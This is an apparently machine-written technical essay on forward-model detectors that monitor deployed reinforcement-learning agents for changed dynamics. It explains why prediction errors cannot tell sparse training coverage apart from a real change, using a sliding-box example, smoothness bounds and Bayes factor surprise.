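# Telling sparse training data from changed dynamics in detectors built on learned forward models

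## How a learned forward model works as a change alarm

A forward-model detector monitors a trained agent once it is deployed. It uses a forward model, a function learned from data that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and raises an alarm when the observed state is too far from the prediction. Agents trained by reinforcement learning need such a monitor because their controllers, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, return an action for any input. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can you trust your Agent?* that such a controller fails silently under conditions far from its training, where it keeps issuing commands without any sign that something is wrong. A worn joint or a slippery floor can be enough to cause this. An alarm leaves time for an emergency stop or for a simpler fallback controller to take over.

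### The agent and the transition law

Haider and colleagues used a simulation in which a robot arm picks up a box from a table and carries it to a marked point. At each time step, the state, s, is a list of 25 numbers that describe the position and motion of the gripper and the box, together with the goal. The action, a, is four numbers that control the gripper. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The researchers trained the policy for three million steps, until it succeeded about 99% of the time, and then froze it.

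If the gripper moves left while holding the box, the box moves too, by an amount that depends on physical properties such as its mass and the friction in the joints. The transition law, P(s'|s,a), combines these effects into the probability of each next state s' given the current state s and action a. A dynamics shift is a change in that law between training and deployment. Haider and colleagues produced one by making the box twenty times heavier. The frozen policy then succeeded in 82 of 100 episodes, down from 99, and dropped the box dangerously in 30.

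An agent's visitation distribution is how often it meets each state-action pair when it follows a given policy. A well-trained arm spends most of its time along the usual routes from box to goal and very little at the table's edges. The distribution depends on the policy as well as the physics. An arm that throws boxes passes through quite different states from one that sets them down, although the transition law is the same for both.

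*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes semantic anomalies, which are changes to the transition law, from sensory anomalies, such as a smudge on a camera lens, which corrupt the observations without changing the transition law. Forward models react to both, and published averages often combine results for the two.

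### From clean transitions to an alarm

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, described the general principle as "anomaly detection by prediction failure". In practice it goes as follows.

The engineer first runs the frozen policy in the unchanged environment and records clean transitions, each a triple (s, a, s'). Danesh and Fern generated 10,000 trajectories per environment, while Haider and colleagues generated only 100 episodes. The engineer must keep part of the clean data out of the fitting, as a calibration set. A neural network usually fits its training data more closely than new data, so a threshold based on training errors would be too low.

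Next comes the fitting of the forward model, usually one or more neural networks that take s and a and return a prediction of s'. The detector then scores each new transition. The residual is the observed next state minus the predicted one, and the simplest score is its squared length. A model that outputs a whole distribution over next states allows another score, the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the observed outcome. For a single coordinate with residual e and a bell-shaped prediction of standard deviation σ it equals

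e²/(2σ²) + log σ + a constant.

The division by σ² matters because it scales the error by the scatter the model predicts. Suppose the box ends up 2 cm from its predicted place. The first term is 0.5 if the model predicts a scatter of 2 cm, and 8 if it predicts a scatter of half a centimetre. The plain squared residual is the same in both cases.

To set the threshold, the engineer computes the score of every transition in the calibration set and takes a high percentile of those scores. With 10,000 calibration transitions and the 95th percentile, 500 of the scores exceed the threshold. Haider and colleagues used the 99th percentile. During deployment, the detector raises an alarm whenever a new score exceeds the threshold. The procedure needs no examples of faults, which is much of its appeal, since nobody can list in advance everything that may go wrong with a robot.

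### Randomness and ignorance in the prediction

A prediction can miss even when the transition law has not changed. One cause is aleatoric noise, which is randomness in the transition law. If the gripper lets go of the box on one of its edges, the box may topple left or right. More data would improve the estimate of the odds but would not make the direction predictable. Another cause is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. A forward model with only a handful of recorded transitions near the table's edge may predict badly there, and a few hundred more from the same place would fix this.

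To handle aleatoric noise, Danesh and Fern trained models that output a distribution instead of a single value. To handle epistemic uncertainty, they used an ensemble of models fitted from different starting points, reasoning that the models' predictions would agree where data is plentiful but tend to differ where it is scarce. They did not try to measure how well their ensembles captured epistemic uncertainty.

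### The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model

Both devices appear in the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, which Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced. ("Out-of-distribution" is the field's broad term for conditions unlike those of training.) PEDM consists of several networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the clean data, and each network maps a state and action to a distribution over the next state. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for such detectors, write the score as

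score = min over m, k of ‖s' − ŝ(m,k)‖²,

where ŝ(m,k) is the k-th next state drawn at random from the distribution of network m. With five networks and ten draws from each there are fifty candidate next states, and the score is the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest of them.

PEDM uses the minimum error over its samples so that the score stays low for randomness the networks have learned. Suppose the toppling box lands 3 cm to the left or right with equal odds, and four samples fall at −3.1, −1.0, 0.4 and 2.8 cm. If the box lands at +3 cm, the nearest sample is 0.2 cm away and the score is 0.04. A model that returned only the average outcome, zero, would have a squared error of 9 on this ordinary event. Danesh and Fern's detector takes the mean distance to all the samples, which here is about 3.2 cm. The drawback of PEDM's rule is that a single sample near the outcome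 keeps the score low, so the detector can miss a dynamics shift that moves outcomes by less than the spread of the samples.

PEDM is still used as a point of comparison. *DEEDEE* (2025), which proposes a faster detector, describes it as the state of the art. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026) compares fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. PEDM was the strongest of the previously published detectors that take the action into account, but the paper's new method scored higher and was about 127 times faster per transition. The new method compares a forward model with a second model that runs backwards in time, but the second model added no measurable benefit. A version with the forward model alone did as well on the main measure and raised its alarms slightly sooner,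 and the researchers recommend that version. The strongest detector in the comparison is therefore still essentially a forward model with a threshold on its errors. Its advantage seems to come from more careful calibration and from averaging the score over the last 20 steps.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers mostly report three quantities. The false-alarm rate is the share of steps on which the detector fires, counting only steps where the transition law is unchanged. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomalous step scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the ranking of scores, so it needs no threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that any particular threshold is a good one. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of an anomaly to the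 first alarm after it. If an episode has no alarm, the delay is counted to the end of the episode.

In the November comparison, PEDM had a false-alarm rate of 4.9% in clean episodes, against a target of 5%, with an AUROC of 0.917 and a mean delay of 12.5 steps. Three of the four faults tested corrupted the recorded observations and the fourth was a stuck actuator, so none closely resembles a heavier box. The earlier benchmark, on a simulated lunar lander, is more informative here. PEDM's average AUROC over nine kinds of anomaly was 0.874, the best of eight detectors. Its AUROC was 0.927 when the researchers enlarged every change of state by a constant factor, and 0.636 when they did so only on steps where the policy commanded the main engine.

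The delay is also less impressive than it looks, because a detector that fired at random on 5% of steps would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average. Real false alarms come in clusters, which lengthens the wait. CUSUM, a classical method that adds up small deviations over time, had nearly the same false-alarm rate in that comparison and took 182 steps. Even so, a delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. In the lunar lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the largest score in the held-out clean data, a cautious rule that makes false alarms rare but misses more real changes.

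### What calibration fixes and what it leaves open

If the threshold is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, then about 5% of clean steps at deployment will lie above it, provided that the agent keeps the same policy and meets states as often as it did during calibration. That is the whole of the guarantee, and it concerns an average. Write d(s,a) for the visitation distribution of the calibration policy and α(s,a) for the false-alarm rate at one particular state and action. Calibration fixes the sum

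α = Σ d(s,a) α(s,a)

and leaves every individual α(s,a) free. A region that accounts for 1% of the arm's steps could set off the alarm on every one of them and raise the overall rate by a single percentage point. Nor does the guarantee survive a change in the weights d(s,a), as happens when the agent starts to explore.

Mittag and colleagues took episodes in which nothing had gone wrong and labelled the last two thirds of each as anomalous. Eight of their fifteen detectors, including PEDM, separated the mislabelled steps from the earlier ones with statistical significance, because clean scores drift during an episode. Prediction errors typically grow near the end of an episode or when the body touches something. A 5% false-alarm rate over a whole episode can therefore be the average of a much lower rate early on and a much higher one later. When the researchers calibrated their own detector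 separately at each time step, its detection delay fell by 16 steps.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept an agent's forward model running after training and compared its predictions for a robot arm, up to 16 steps ahead, with what the arm then did. With the environment exactly as in training, the smoothed error peaked at around 1.5 while the arm found a ball, picked it up and carried it to its target, then settled at about 0.4 once the arm was simply holding the ball in place. When the researchers then tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint to imitate a defect, the error rose to about 1.0, still well below the peak a few hundred steps earlier. A single threshold low enough to catch the defect would also have raised an alarm during the ordinary pick-up.

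A large residual shows that the prediction was wrong, but not why. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes an agent in a state it met too rarely in training from an agent whose environment has a new transition function. Either can produce a large residual. In Haider and colleagues' box-moving task, PEDM's AUROC against clean episodes was 0.78 when the box weighed twenty times as much as usual and 0.77 when an ordinary box started near the edge of the table.

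## Why thin training data and changed dynamics produce the same error

PEDM's near-identical results for the heavy box and for the box at the table's edge are what the arithmetic of a residual would lead one to expect. Take a single state and action. Let m₀ be the mean next state under the transition law during training, m₁ the mean under the law at deployment, and ŝ the model's prediction. The residual splits into three parts:

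s' − ŝ = (s' − m₁) + (m₁ − m₀) + (m₀ − ŝ).

Here s' − m₁ is aleatoric noise, which averages zero and has variance σ². The difference m₁ − m₀, or D for short, is the shift in the mean next state, and it is zero if the dynamics have not changed. The difference m₀ − ŝ, or b, is the amount by which the prediction misses the old mean. Assume for the moment that b consists only of coverage error, the part of a residual that exists because the model had too little data near that state and action. Squaring the residual and averaging over the noise gives

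E[(s' − ŝ)²] = σ² + (b + D)².

The products that involve the noise vanish because the noise averages zero. A state with several coordinates has one such formula for each.

The score therefore depends on b and D only through their sum. A coverage error of 3 cm on an unchanged table raises it as much as a 3 cm shift where the model's prediction was perfect. If b and D have opposite signs, they can cancel, and a real change can leave the score at its ordinary level. PEDM measures the distance to the nearest of fifty samples, which changes how noise enters the score, but this doesn't separate b from D because the samples scatter around the networks' predictions.

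Collecting more transitions at deployment does not separate the two either. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, Gardille and Ahmad (2023) assumed that a forward model's errors scatter around zero as long as the dynamics are unchanged. Their detector applies a t-test to the mean of the last T errors, so it counts any lasting bias as a change, whatever its cause. In a simulated driving task where a car has to brake for an obstacle, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 when they raised the car's acceleration by 10%. The test became reliable after about 50 0.1-second steps.

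That is a respectable result for a subtle change, but it depends on b being zero. Where b is not zero, averaging makes matters worse, because the test statistic grows with the square root of T. A steady coverage error of one fifth of the noise's standard deviation gives a statistic of about 1.4 after 50 steps and 2.8 after 200, well past the usual cutoff of about 2. Averaging over more steps therefore gives stronger evidence of a bias, but doesn't show whether thin training data or changed dynamics caused it.

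### A sliding box

A small example shows where b comes from. Suppose the arm pushes a box along a table and lets go, and friction brings the box to rest. The distance it slides is proportional to the square of its release speed x, so with suitable units the true increment in position is x². The engineer records many noise-free pushes with release speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forward model is a straight line.

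Least squares gives the line a slope equal to the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the point of average speed and average distance, (1/2, 1/3), so it predicts a distance of x − 1/6. Within the recorded range, its error is x² − x + 1/6. This is 1/6 at either end and −1/12 in the middle, so the size of the error never exceeds 1/6. A threshold just above 1/6 would produce no false alarms, however many more pushes were made in this range.

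| Release speed | Friction since training | Actual slide | Predicted slide | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | unchanged | 4 | 1.833 | 2.167 |
| 0.5 | fell to a tenth | 2.5 | 0.333 | 2.167 |
| 2 | doubled | 2 | 1.833 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | doubled | 0.125 | 0.333 | −0.208 |

At speed 2 on the unchanged table, b accounts for the entire residual of 2.167. At speed 0.5 with almost no friction, b is only −0.083, but the change in friction adds 2.25, so the residual is again 2.167. A threshold on the residual therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

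Doubling the friction produces the cancellation at speed 2, where it makes D equal to −2. This offsets nearly all of b, so the detector stays silent, even though it raises an alarm for the same fast push when the friction hasn't changed. At speed 0.5 the doubling shows up slightly, because b is too small there to offset it.

Large video models can go wrong in a similar way. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling. They gave the first 12 of 48 frames to V-JEPA2-G, a model that predicts an internal encoding of the remaining frames, and measured its error. Stopping is ordinary on a platform and impossible over an opening, but it produced the higher average error in both settings.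 Falling through the platform therefore scored lower than landing on it. A threshold fitted on 24 separate scenes flagged about 69% of the physically lawful clips, including every ordinary landing. The ranking of errors depended on whether the sphere stopped, not on whether its motion was physically possible. The experiment does not show how much of this came from thin coverage and how much from some other difficulty in predicting a sudden stop.

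### Coverage error and a model's other errors

So far b has stood for coverage error alone. In practice it also includes errors from other sources, which can be distinguished by what reduces them. Nothing the engineer does reduces noise. A richer model reduces error from limited capacity, where the model's form cannot represent the true dynamics. If training stopped too early, more passes over the same data reduce the resulting error. More data from the region in question removes coverage error.

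The straight line shows how these errors can mix. Its error of 0.167 at speed 1 comes entirely from limited capacity, since even a million more pushes between 0 and 1 would not reduce it. The error at speed 2 is mixed. Had the recorded speeds run evenly from 0 to 2, the best line would have been 2x − 2/3, which misses by 0.667 at speed 2. By that comparison, 1.5 of the 2.167 is coverage error and the rest is capacity error. But a quadratic model fitted to the original pushes would have been exactly right at speed 2, so the whole error could equally be attributed to the straight line's limited capacity. Thin coverage causes error only when the model extrapolates wrongly, and the size of that error depends on the model as much as on the data.

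In a 2024 study, Haider and colleagues made much the same distinction, naming three causes of situations unknown to an agent: changes in the environment after training, lack of exploration during training, and insufficient learning. Insufficient learning includes limited capacity and "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier skills as a network learns new ones. Lack of exploration includes very rare events, and they noted that it can make a situation unknown even if the environment has not changed. They also pointed out that an engineer could in principle uncover unexplored regions and insufficient learning before deployment because, unlike later changes, both are already present in the training environment. Mittag and colleagues likewise called a large forward residual ambiguous, and added that it can also come from ordinary transitions with several possible outcomes or from actions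 whose effects are hard to learn.

Coverage error is the most troublesome of these errors for an alarm because calibration mostly doesn't account for it. Noise, limited capacity and unfinished training all raise the scores in the calibration set, and so raise the threshold. But the calibration data come from the same policy as the training data and are thin in the same places. In the example, they contain nothing above speed 1, and the residual at speed 2 is thirteen times the largest error in the calibration set.

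### Few samples and none

"Too little data" can mean a few samples or none, and the difference matters. Consider a forward model that is simply a table, with one cell for each state and action, in which the engineer stores the average of the n next states recorded there. That average has variance σ²/n around the true mean. On unchanged dynamics the expected squared residual, averaged over the possible recordings, is therefore

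σ² + σ²/n = (1 + 1/n) σ².

A cell with one sample has, on average, twice the squared residual of a cell with very many samples, and a cell with ten samples has 10% more. If the noise is Gaussian and the threshold gives 5% false alarms in a well-sampled cell, it gives about 17% in a cell with one sample. The extra false alarms are a nuisance, but having few samples cannot produce residuals many times larger than the noise.

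A table makes no prediction for an empty cell, so it produces no error there. A neural network returns a number for any input by extending the pattern it fitted elsewhere, and the fitting does not limit how wrong that number can be. The straight line, for example, is off by 2.167 at speed 2 and by 20.167 at speed 5. The large coverage errors come from this kind of extrapolation, not from small samples as such.

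An unusual action can take a model outside its training data as easily as an unusual state can. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) compared robot dynamics models built from different kinds of data. The model learned from demonstrations predicted states with low error, but it was brittle when the researchers perturbed the actions beyond anything in those demonstrations. A low average error on the usual routes is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict the result of an unusual command given in a familiar position.

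One run in Domberg and Schildbach (2025) shows both kinds of error in succession. Their agent was landing a simulated spacecraft using only images when they applied a force that pushed the craft up and to the right. The predicted images still showed it descending, so this real disturbance produced a large prediction error. The error shrank over the next steps. Then the craft drifted so far to the right that the model could no longer represent it, and it vanished from the predicted images. This time the error arose because the model had met that position too rarely in training. Domberg and Schildbach concluded that a prediction error by itself gives no insight into its source. The detector in their follow-up paper, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), is not designed to distinguish an unseen state from a damaged robot.

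### The two-worlds argument

Outside the training data, no score computed from the same data as the residual can distinguish thin training data from changed dynamics unless the engineer adds some assumption about the dynamics. The argument is as follows.

1. All the information a detector holds about the old transition law comes from recorded data, and the data cover only some state-action pairs.
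2. Two transition laws, A and B, can agree on every covered pair and differ at some uncovered pair z.
3. Recording data under A and recording data under B then give the same results, apart from chance. The forward model, the calibration scores and the threshold are the same too.
4. At deployment the environment follows law A. If it also followed A during training, nothing has changed. If it followed B during training, the transition law at z has changed. The transitions observed at deployment look the same in both cases.

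The detector therefore fires at z with the same probability whether or not the dynamics have changed. Its detection rate there equals its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than guessing.

The sliding box could be in either of two worlds. In world A the table is uniform. In world B a rougher strip, with twice the friction, begins one unit from the point of release. No recorded push sent the box further than one unit, so the recordings are identical in both worlds. A box released at speed 2 would slide 4 units in world A, but in world B it would slide one unit at ordinary friction and then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 units on the strip, or 2.5 in all. If a box released at speed 2 now slides 4 units, either this is world A and nothing has changed, or it is world B and somebody has smoothed out the strip since training.

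The argument concerns the data, not the method, so it also applies to larger networks, ensembles and longer training. More recordings from the same places would not help either. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) gives a related result on learning a policy from a fixed set of recordings. However much data there is from the states that a good policy keeps returning to, the learned policy may still have a small chance of leaving them, and learning how to get back quickly is impossible without data from outside those states.

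Two papers prove closely related results. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers tests of whether a system will stay within a set tolerance under new conditions. It proves that if those conditions fall outside the range of the baseline data more often than the permitted rate of violations, two systems can behave identically throughout that range even though only one meets the requirement. For classifiers, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the same training data and the same new inputs can fit two kinds of shift with different error rates, so a method that estimates the error correctly for one must get it wrong for the other.

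In both of those results, the outcomes at deployment are missing. A forward-model detector does observe the next state, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the observed next states reveal only the current law at z. Telling whether the dynamics have changed also requires the old law at z, which no observation made after training can supply.

The same gap appears even when outcomes are available in both settings. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) examined why a model that predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia was only 61% accurate in Maryland. They compared the relationship between personal characteristics and employment only for kinds of people common in both states. They put poor performance on rare or unseen kinds of people in a separate term, which they computed from Maryland outcomes alone and attributed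 to the change in population. If the relationship had also changed for those people, that term would have included the effect.

The argument applies only to changes that leave every covered state-action pair as it was. Many faults also change covered pairs. A worn joint or a slippery floor usually affects familiar movements too, as the doubled friction did at speed 0.5, and the forward model can reveal the fault there. It remains undecidable whether a residual at the uncovered pair itself comes from thin training data or changed dynamics.

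### What a smoothness assumption adds

The obvious objection is that two such worlds may not both be possible. Real machines seldom behave one way at one speed and completely differently at a slightly different speed, so nearby data should give some information about z.

They do, if the engineer knows how fast the dynamics can vary. The usual way to express this is a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that the mean outcomes at two state-action pairs never differ by more than L times the distance between the pairs. Suppose that noise never exceeds ε, that the nearest recorded pair lies at distance d from z, and that the recorded outcome there was y. Under the old law the outcome at z must then lie within

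L·d + 2ε

of y, with one ε for the noise in the recording and one for the noise in the new observation. An outcome further away than that proves a change. A closer one proves nothing.

For the sliding box, the steepest slope of x² between speeds 0 and 2 is 4, so take L = 4. The nearest recorded push to speed 2 is at speed 1, where the box slid 1 unit. The old law therefore allows any slide up to 5 units, so the observed slide of 4 does not prove that the dynamics changed. At speed 0.5 there are recorded pushes arbitrarily close by, so the permitted range shrinks to almost exactly 0.25, and a slide of 2.5 does prove a change. The bound therefore distinguishes the two cases, which no threshold on the residual could do because both residuals are 2.167.

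At speed 2 the gain is modest. Friction would have to fall by more than a fifth before the slide exceeded 5 units and proved the change. No increase in friction could be proved at that speed, because the lower end of the permitted range is −3, below any possible slide. The rough strip of world B is also well within the bound, since the slide there never grows faster than 2 units per unit of speed. Both worlds therefore remain possible, and the argument still holds for any change small enough to keep the slide within the permitted range.

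Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. Each noisy recording implies an upper and a lower limit on the unknown dynamics at every other point, and these limits widen with distance. The tightest limits at each point form a band that must contain the old dynamics. The algorithm then checks whether any sequence of true states, with noise inside its bounds, could have produced a whole new trajectory without leaving the band. If none could, the trajectory is incompatible with the old dynamics. Jin and colleagues state explicitly that the test cannot confirm that the dynamics are unchanged. They also proved that removing recordings can only widen the band, so thin coverage makes the test less likely to flag a change. A threshold on residuals, by contrast, fires more readily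 where data is thin.

The difficulty is choosing L. When it is unknown, Jin and colleagues estimate it from the steepest slope between any two recorded points, with a correction for noise. In the example, pushes at speeds between 0 and 1 would give an estimate near 2. With L = 2, the longest slide permitted at speed 2 is 3 units, so an ordinary slide of 4 units would count as proof of a change. They looked for a statistical guarantee that the estimate is right with high probability, but such a guarantee covers only points from the same source as the recordings, and the recordings can't establish how steeply the dynamics vary elsewhere.

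Every deep neural network has a Lipschitz constant, and *ModelGuard* (2021) uses this to check, while a system is running, whether an observation is consistent with a given model. This check helps detect that b + D is not zero. But knowing the forward model's Lipschitz constant doesn't show how the old environment behaved where the model had no data, because the environment may vary faster than the network does.

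*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) proves a similar result for classification. A learner can identify the category of an input outside the training range if the input lies within a certain distance of that range, and this distance grows with the separation between the correct category and its nearest rival. A stronger assumption can allow extrapolation further from the training data. An engineer who knew that the slide is always some constant times x² could calculate the constant from a single push and then test the table at any speed. But people generally learn a forward model from data because they do not have such a formula, and if the formula is wrong, the test will report changes that never happened.

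### The heavy box and the box at the edge

The 2024 study by Haider and colleagues is still the most direct experimental comparison of the two causes. Besides testing the heavy box, they ran the frozen policy for 100 episodes with an ordinary box placed near the edges of the table, outside the usual range of starting positions, and kept the physics the same as in training. The policy succeeded in 89 of those episodes and dropped the box dangerously in 12. By the researchers' own list of causes, this looks like a lack of exploration, although they grouped it with the changes to the environment.

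Haider and colleagues compared PEDM with two other detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far the current state is from the closest state in the training data and ignores transitions. The recurrent detector uses a recurrent network to predict several steps ahead. For the box at the edge, the AUROCs were 0.77 for PEDM, 0.83 for the nearest-neighbour detector and 0.73 for the recurrent one. For the heavy box, they were 0.78, 0.76 and 0.77 respectively. The researchers attributed this pattern to what each detector measures. In their view, an extreme position is easy to recognise from the state alone, and the movements there are still fairly predictable, while a heavier box makes the movements themselves unpredictable.

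The ordering fits that explanation, but the gaps are small, and the study covers only one task and reports no error bars. The labels are also crude. Haider and colleagues counted every step of a perturbed episode as anomalous, even those before the gripper touched the heavy box, when its weight could make no difference. This probably lowers the heavy-box figures. Nobody compared the two kinds of anomaly directly, and separate AUROCs against clean episodes do not show that the two kinds have the same distribution of scores. The agreement to within 0.01 is therefore partly luck. Still, PEDM reacted to unfamiliar positions about as strongly as to a twentyfold change in mass. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* argues that detectors of changed transitions cannot identify unfamiliar states as a cause. An AUROC of 0.77 is compatible with that, because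 the detector can respond to such states without being able to tell that they are the reason.

The nearest-neighbour detector cannot detect a change in transitions, so its 0.76 on the heavy box must have come from unusual states that the heavier box brought about. Part of PEDM's 0.78 may therefore come from coverage error in those states rather than directly from the weight. Mittag and colleagues found a clearer instance in their lunar lander benchmark, where the best detector of a stuck engine control, with an AUROC of 0.919, only estimates how common each state is. They also noted that enlarging every change of state drives the lander into regions on which its policy never trained, and their comparison deliberately includes such knock-on effects. PEDM's AUROC for that fault rose from 0.61 when the changes were 15% larger to 0.93 when they were 120% larger. The rise is probably due in part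 to a larger D, which is easier to detect, but b may also have grown because the lander strays further as the fault grows.

A simulator would allow a cleaner measurement. For each step of a heavy-box episode, one could reset an ordinary simulation to the same state, apply the same action and record the next state. The difference between that state and the next state in the heavy-box episode is D, and the rest of the residual is the model's own error.

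Later work has retested PEDM but has not repeated the comparison. Neither of the two 2026 benchmarks by Mittag and colleagues includes a condition in which only the starting position changes. The closest is their lunar lander test with mislabelled clean episodes, in which PEDM and four other detectors separated the later steps from the earlier ones with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. When Mittag and colleagues compared faulty steps with clean steps from the same moment of an episode, PEDM's average fell from 0.935 to 0.874. In this second environment too, PEDM's errors therefore differ between groups of steps that obey the same physics. It is unknown whether thin coverage causes the difference here, since a touchdown may simply be hard to predict.

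## Discounting an error by the model's own uncertainty

A threshold on the residual treats the two sliding boxes with a residual of 2.167 alike, even though the forward model had different amounts of data near each. At speed 0.5 it had plenty of recorded pushes nearby, so an error of that size is surprising. At speed 2 it had none, so a large error was to be expected. An obvious remedy is to count an error as evidence of changed dynamics only to the extent that the data justified a precise prediction. The detector then needs an estimate of the model's uncertainty at each state and action, and the remedy is only as reliable as that estimate.

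### The normalised residual

For one coordinate with residual r, the normalised residual is

z² = r² / (σ² + v).

Here σ² is the variance of the aleatoric noise, and v is the epistemic variance, which measures how far the true mean may lie from the predicted mean because data is limited.

When the forward model is a table of averages, v is σ²/n for a cell with n samples. If the dynamics haven't changed, the normalised residual averages exactly 1 in every sampled cell. If the noise is also Gaussian, a threshold set for 5% false alarms gives 5% even in a cell with a single sample, where the plain squared residual gave about 17%.

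Discounting the error makes the detector less sensitive. Suppose a dynamics shift moves the mean outcome by three times the standard deviation of the noise. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector catches the shift from a single step 85% of the time in a well-sampled cell and 56% of the time in a cell with one sample. If the epistemic standard deviation is ten times that of the noise, the detection rate is 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

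A neural network has no sample count to put into the formula, so engineers usually estimate v from an ensemble. Each member outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The average of the members' variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic part (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). Say five networks predict that the box will stop at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cm, each with a noise variance of 1. Their means have a variance of 2, so the total variance is 3. If the box stops at 13 cm, the squared error is 9 and the normalised residual is 9/3 = 3. If all five had predicted 10 cm, the total variance would have been 1 and the normalised residual 9.

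PEDM already applies a rough discount of this kind. When its networks disagree, its fifty samples spread more widely, so one of them is more likely to fall near the outcome. PEDM still reacted to the ordinary box near the table's edge, so the discount was far from complete.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) gives some direct support for using disagreement in this way. Its method uses disagreement to decide how far to rely on a forward model when generating artificial training data. In an ensemble trained on a simulated pendulum whose recorded states formed a spiral, the networks disagreed least near the spiral, where the model's error was also low. The paper states that the method assumes each network is flexible enough to represent the true dynamics.

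### The Bayes factor

Bayesian statistics offers a more principled discount, because it compares two explanations of the same observation. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, studied an environment whose hidden parameters usually stay the same but, with a small probability p at each step, jump to new values drawn from a fixed prior distribution. They define the Bayes factor surprise of an observation as

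BF = (its probability if the law has just been redrawn) / (its probability under current beliefs).

Multiplying the prior odds of a change, p/(1 − p), by this factor gives the odds after the observation.

For example, a state-action pair might have two possible outcomes, L and R. The chance of R is unknown, and the prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n visits that all gave L, the probability of R on the next visit is 1/(n + 2) if the dynamics are unchanged. If the dynamics have changed and the chance of R has been redrawn from the prior, the probability is 1/2. After 98 visits that all gave L, a single R therefore gives a Bayes factor of (1/2)/(1/100) = 50 in favor of changed dynamics.

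For three Rs in a row, the beliefs must be updated after each R before the next is predicted. Under the old law, the probability is (1/100)(2/101)(3/102), or 1 in 171,700. Under a law redrawn just before the first R, it is (1/2)(2/3)(3/4) = 1/4, which is 42,925 times as high. The table gives the same calculation for sparser data, and its last column assumes a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that the law has changed.

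| Recorded visits, all L | BF for one R | BF for three Rs | Probability of a change after three Rs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 50 | 42,925 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

After 98 recorded Ls, a single R gives a factor of 50, but after one recorded L it would take 98 Rs in a row to reach the same factor. Evidence of a change requires data from both before and after it, and plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. With no recorded visits, the factor stays at 1 whatever the outcomes, so the odds of a change don't move. This is the two-worlds argument in numerical form. A prior that links neighbouring states, such as a smoothness assumption, would move the factor away from 1, but the result would then depend on that link being right.

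### Raw surprise

The negative log-likelihood score, also called raw surprise or Shannon surprise, involves no comparison with a redrawn law, which matters most when many outcomes are possible. Suppose the box can stop in any of 1,000 squares. On the first visit to a new state, when all the squares are equally likely, the surprise is ln 1,000, or 6.9, wherever the box stops. An R after 98 Ls has a surprise of only 4.6. A threshold low enough to flag the R would also flag every first visit to a new state, although the Bayes factor there is 1.

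Liakoni and colleagues note more generally that an outcome's Bayes factor is 1 whenever the prior and the current beliefs give it the same probability, however small, while its raw surprise grows as that probability shrinks. People also seem to respond differently to what is new and to what contradicts their expectations. In the experiments in *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), novelty drove participants' exploration before they first found a reward, while surprise made them learn faster.

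The normalised residual lies somewhere between the two measures. Suppose the current prediction is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² + v, and the prediction from the prior alone has mean μ₀ and variance σ² + τ². For an observation y,

2 log BF = (y − μ)²/(σ² + v) − (y − μ₀)²/(σ² + τ²) + log[(σ² + v)/(σ² + τ²)].

The first term is the normalised residual. The second accounts for how badly a redrawn law would have predicted the same observation, and the third for the difference in width between the two predictions. In a never-visited state the two predictions are identical, so the terms cancel and log BF is 0. The normalised residual alone still averages 1 there, and a threshold on it still raises alarms on 5% of steps, which carry no information about a change.

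### What a calibrated model would miss

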